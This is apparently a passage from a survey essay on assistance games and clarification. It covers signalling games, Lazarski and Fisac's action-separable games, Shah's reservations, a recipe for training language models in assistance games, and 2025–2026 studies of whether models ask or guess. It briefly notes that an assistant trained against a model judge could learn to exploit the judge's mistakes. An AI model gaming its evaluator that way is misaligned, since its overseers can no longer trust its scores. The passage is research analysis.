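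The guarantees fail if the wishes can respond to earlier rounds, as a small game from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues shows. There are three possible wishes, the human has only two signals, and the pair earns 1 point when the assistant guesses the wish. In hindsight, the best fixed code covers the two most common wishes and is right at least two-thirds of the time. But each signal can make the assistant more than 50 per cent likely to guess only one particular wish, so at least one of the three wishes has no reliable signal. An opponent who knows both players' habits can always choose such a wish, and the pair will get it right at most half the time. On average, the pair therefore falls behind the best code by at least a sixth of a point per round, or 100 points over 600 rounds. Real preferences that react to an assistant probably don't change in the most confusing way possible, so this result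 doesn't rule out learning to help people like Bob or Diana.

The results apply to a narrower problem than the pie example. The human's preference can change in every round, so the assistant has no lasting θ to learn and no reason to prepare for a later answer. It learns how the human signals and which actions earn high reward. The human also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed preference as future work.

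### When one move settles the question

Lazarski and Fisac instead look for games in which the human's first move fully reveals their objective, so the number of beliefs the robot must consider doesn't grow. Their robot reasons in four steps.

1. It works out what a human with each goal would do if she ignored the robot.
2. It works out how a robot that expected this would respond to each of her moves, allowing for some mistakes.
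3. It works out which move she would choose for each goal if she anticipated those responses.
4. If no move is best for two different goals, it treats her move as an announcement of her goal.

In their block-building example, the first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block and the robot places the other. Each right block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.25, and the robot in step 2 chooses with β = 1, the human's moves have these values in step 3.

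| Her goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the second shape and anticipates the robot's response should place the block on top, because a block at the side might mislead the robot. The best move now depends on the goal, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the human wants the first shape. It then places its own block at the side, and the pair gets the full 2 points.

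Fern and colleagues simplified the computation by assuming that all doubt about the goal will vanish after one step. This is true in these games, so their method gives an optimal strategy for the whole game. Once the robot has worked out how to play when it knows the goal, the method's running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. With ten goals, three human actions and four robot actions, that is 120 combinations.

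Lazarski and Fisac call such games action-separable. Every goal must have its own signal, and giving that signal must still let the pair do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions and reports when a game fails them.

The first condition is demanding because it requires at least as many human moves as goals. A player in the Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions, but there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal houses. Lazarski and Fisac leave to later work the case where a move only narrows down the goal. The method also can't help a robot while its owner is out, because she makes no moves for it to interpret.

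The robot also has to be right that the human is signalling. If she ignores the robot, and her goals are as likely as the robot thinks, a robot that treats her block as an announcement earns 1.25 points on average, while one that takes it at face value earns 1.5. If she does signal, the robot that treats the block as an announcement earns 2, and the other still earns 1.5. The robot can also be certain of her goal only if she chooses very precisely. If she signals with β = 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the first shape only to about 0.4, and the robot still builds the second shape. With β = 3, the belief rises to 0.67, and the robot builds the first.

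Other researchers have raised this sensitivity as an objection to robots that look for signals. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong, and so gives her more control. In the block game, a person who learned the convention could get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

### Training a system and describing what it does

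A system might also behave like an assistant without explicitly computing any of this. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished between how developers train a system and what it then does. Under that distinction, a language model that learns from human feedback could still consider several interpretations of a request, ask about them, and use the reply.

However, deep learning gives developers little control over whether this happens. Training in effect searches for a program that scores well. Developers can only check its behavior on the inputs they try, and many different programs can behave the same way on those inputs.

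Suppose two models learn to ask "Brazilian or European?" before translating a letter into Portuguese. One asks because it is unsure and the answer would change the translation, while the other has learned to ask whenever someone mentions Portuguese. If none of the training letters shows where the recipient lives, both models get the same score. Given a letter addressed to São Paulo, the first model translates it without asking, but the second still asks. The difference would matter more if the request were to delete files.

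In the TalkRL interview, Shah still agreed with the principle. He thought AI systems should learn what people want and act on it in one integrated process, and he planned to keep arguing for this in projects at DeepMind. But he didn't expect to do more work on the mathematics, and he thought designing algorithms to optimise the assistance objective directly would have less impact than other work.

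He has since given more specific reasons. Assistance algorithms rely on explicit probability distributions over very large spaces of reward functions, and researchers have no great techniques for handling such distributions. He expected scaled-up deep learning to produce AI with general human-level abilities before researchers developed such techniques. He would have been much keener on assistance games if progress had come from explicit planning and search.

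His other concern was that the approach may have narrow safety margins, because a slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward and then to disaster. He wasn't sure of this, since a robot would see plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered. If this were his only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while the rest looked for approaches with wider margins.

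Shah was less worried about an assistant optimising a fixed reward once it has finished learning. An ideal assistant with a billion years to act would gain by spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about the reward, if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. This argument also assumes that the human model and the set of candidate rewards are right.

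### A training recipe for language models

*AssistanceZero* somewhat weakens the objection about distributions, since its network learned a useful belief over a huge set of houses. But the goal was a grid of cells, and the true blueprint was available after each training game. The paper also outlines how developers could train a language model in an assistance game instead of using RLHF.

1. The user's and the assistant's messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state.
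2. θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection.
3. A language model that has read the description plays the user, possibly after extra training on real conversations.
4. When the conversation ends, another language model that has read the description judges whether the task is complete.

The assistant never sees the description, so it has a reason to ask when the request is unclear. Fooling the simulated user wouldn't help it, because the judge scores the result against the real task. In a programming version, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to find bugs the user hasn't noticed.

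This recipe needs no explicit distribution over rewards, only tasks drawn from the collection, and the network can represent its uncertainty in any way that works. But the recipe doesn't reveal which program the network has learned. The assistant's behavior also depends heavily on the simulated user. If that user answers every question patiently, the assistant will learn that questions impose little burden. And although the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the user, it could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

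*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) builds more realistic simulated users by training language models on the user's side of real conversations. Each model gets a general statement of what the user wants, without the details, and learns to write the user's next message. In early tests, this worked better than giving the models no goal or a complete specification. The recipe needs users who don't state every detail at the start, because otherwise the assistant would have nothing to ask about.

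### Do current models ask or guess?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that ordinary training mostly produces models that guess. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, the models almost always answered. The models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and giving them relevant passages made them ask less.

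Su and Cardie conclude that the models can recognise ambiguity but that training rewards them for hiding it. The evidence that they can recognise it is weaker than it looks, because many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that called 70 per cent of questions ambiguous at random would correctly identify about 70 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The newest model tested is GPT-4.1, which is old by late 2026.

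More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the low setting it asked for clarification very rarely. They suggest that the model spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer to the interpretation it had already chosen. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that models built for reasoning were more likely to ask than other models. The two findings are compatible because the first compares settings of one model and the second compares different models, on different tasks.

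The 2025 paper also found that people rarely ask clarifying questions when language is ambiguous, mostly because speakers leave things vague to save time. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. An assistant that asks few questions is therefore not necessarily failing, and an ideal assistant would also skip many of them.

Researchers can train models to ask more selectively. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose a table lists a company's losses for both 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for the loss without naming a year. If the reply "2019" raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the question earns log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64. An irrelevant question, whose reply leaves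 the probability unchanged, earns 0. The reward ignores how much a wrong answer would harm the user. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate component to choose between asking and answering. This component chose the right number of questions more often than two general reinforcement-learning methods did.

One way to test whether a model asks questions for the reasons an assistant would is to change how much the answers are worth and see whether its behaviour changes. This is a better test than counting questions, which can't show the model's reasons. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they let the simulated user correct mistakes. Only REVOIR responded by asking less, and it calculates the value of each question explicitly instead of relying on what the model learned in training.
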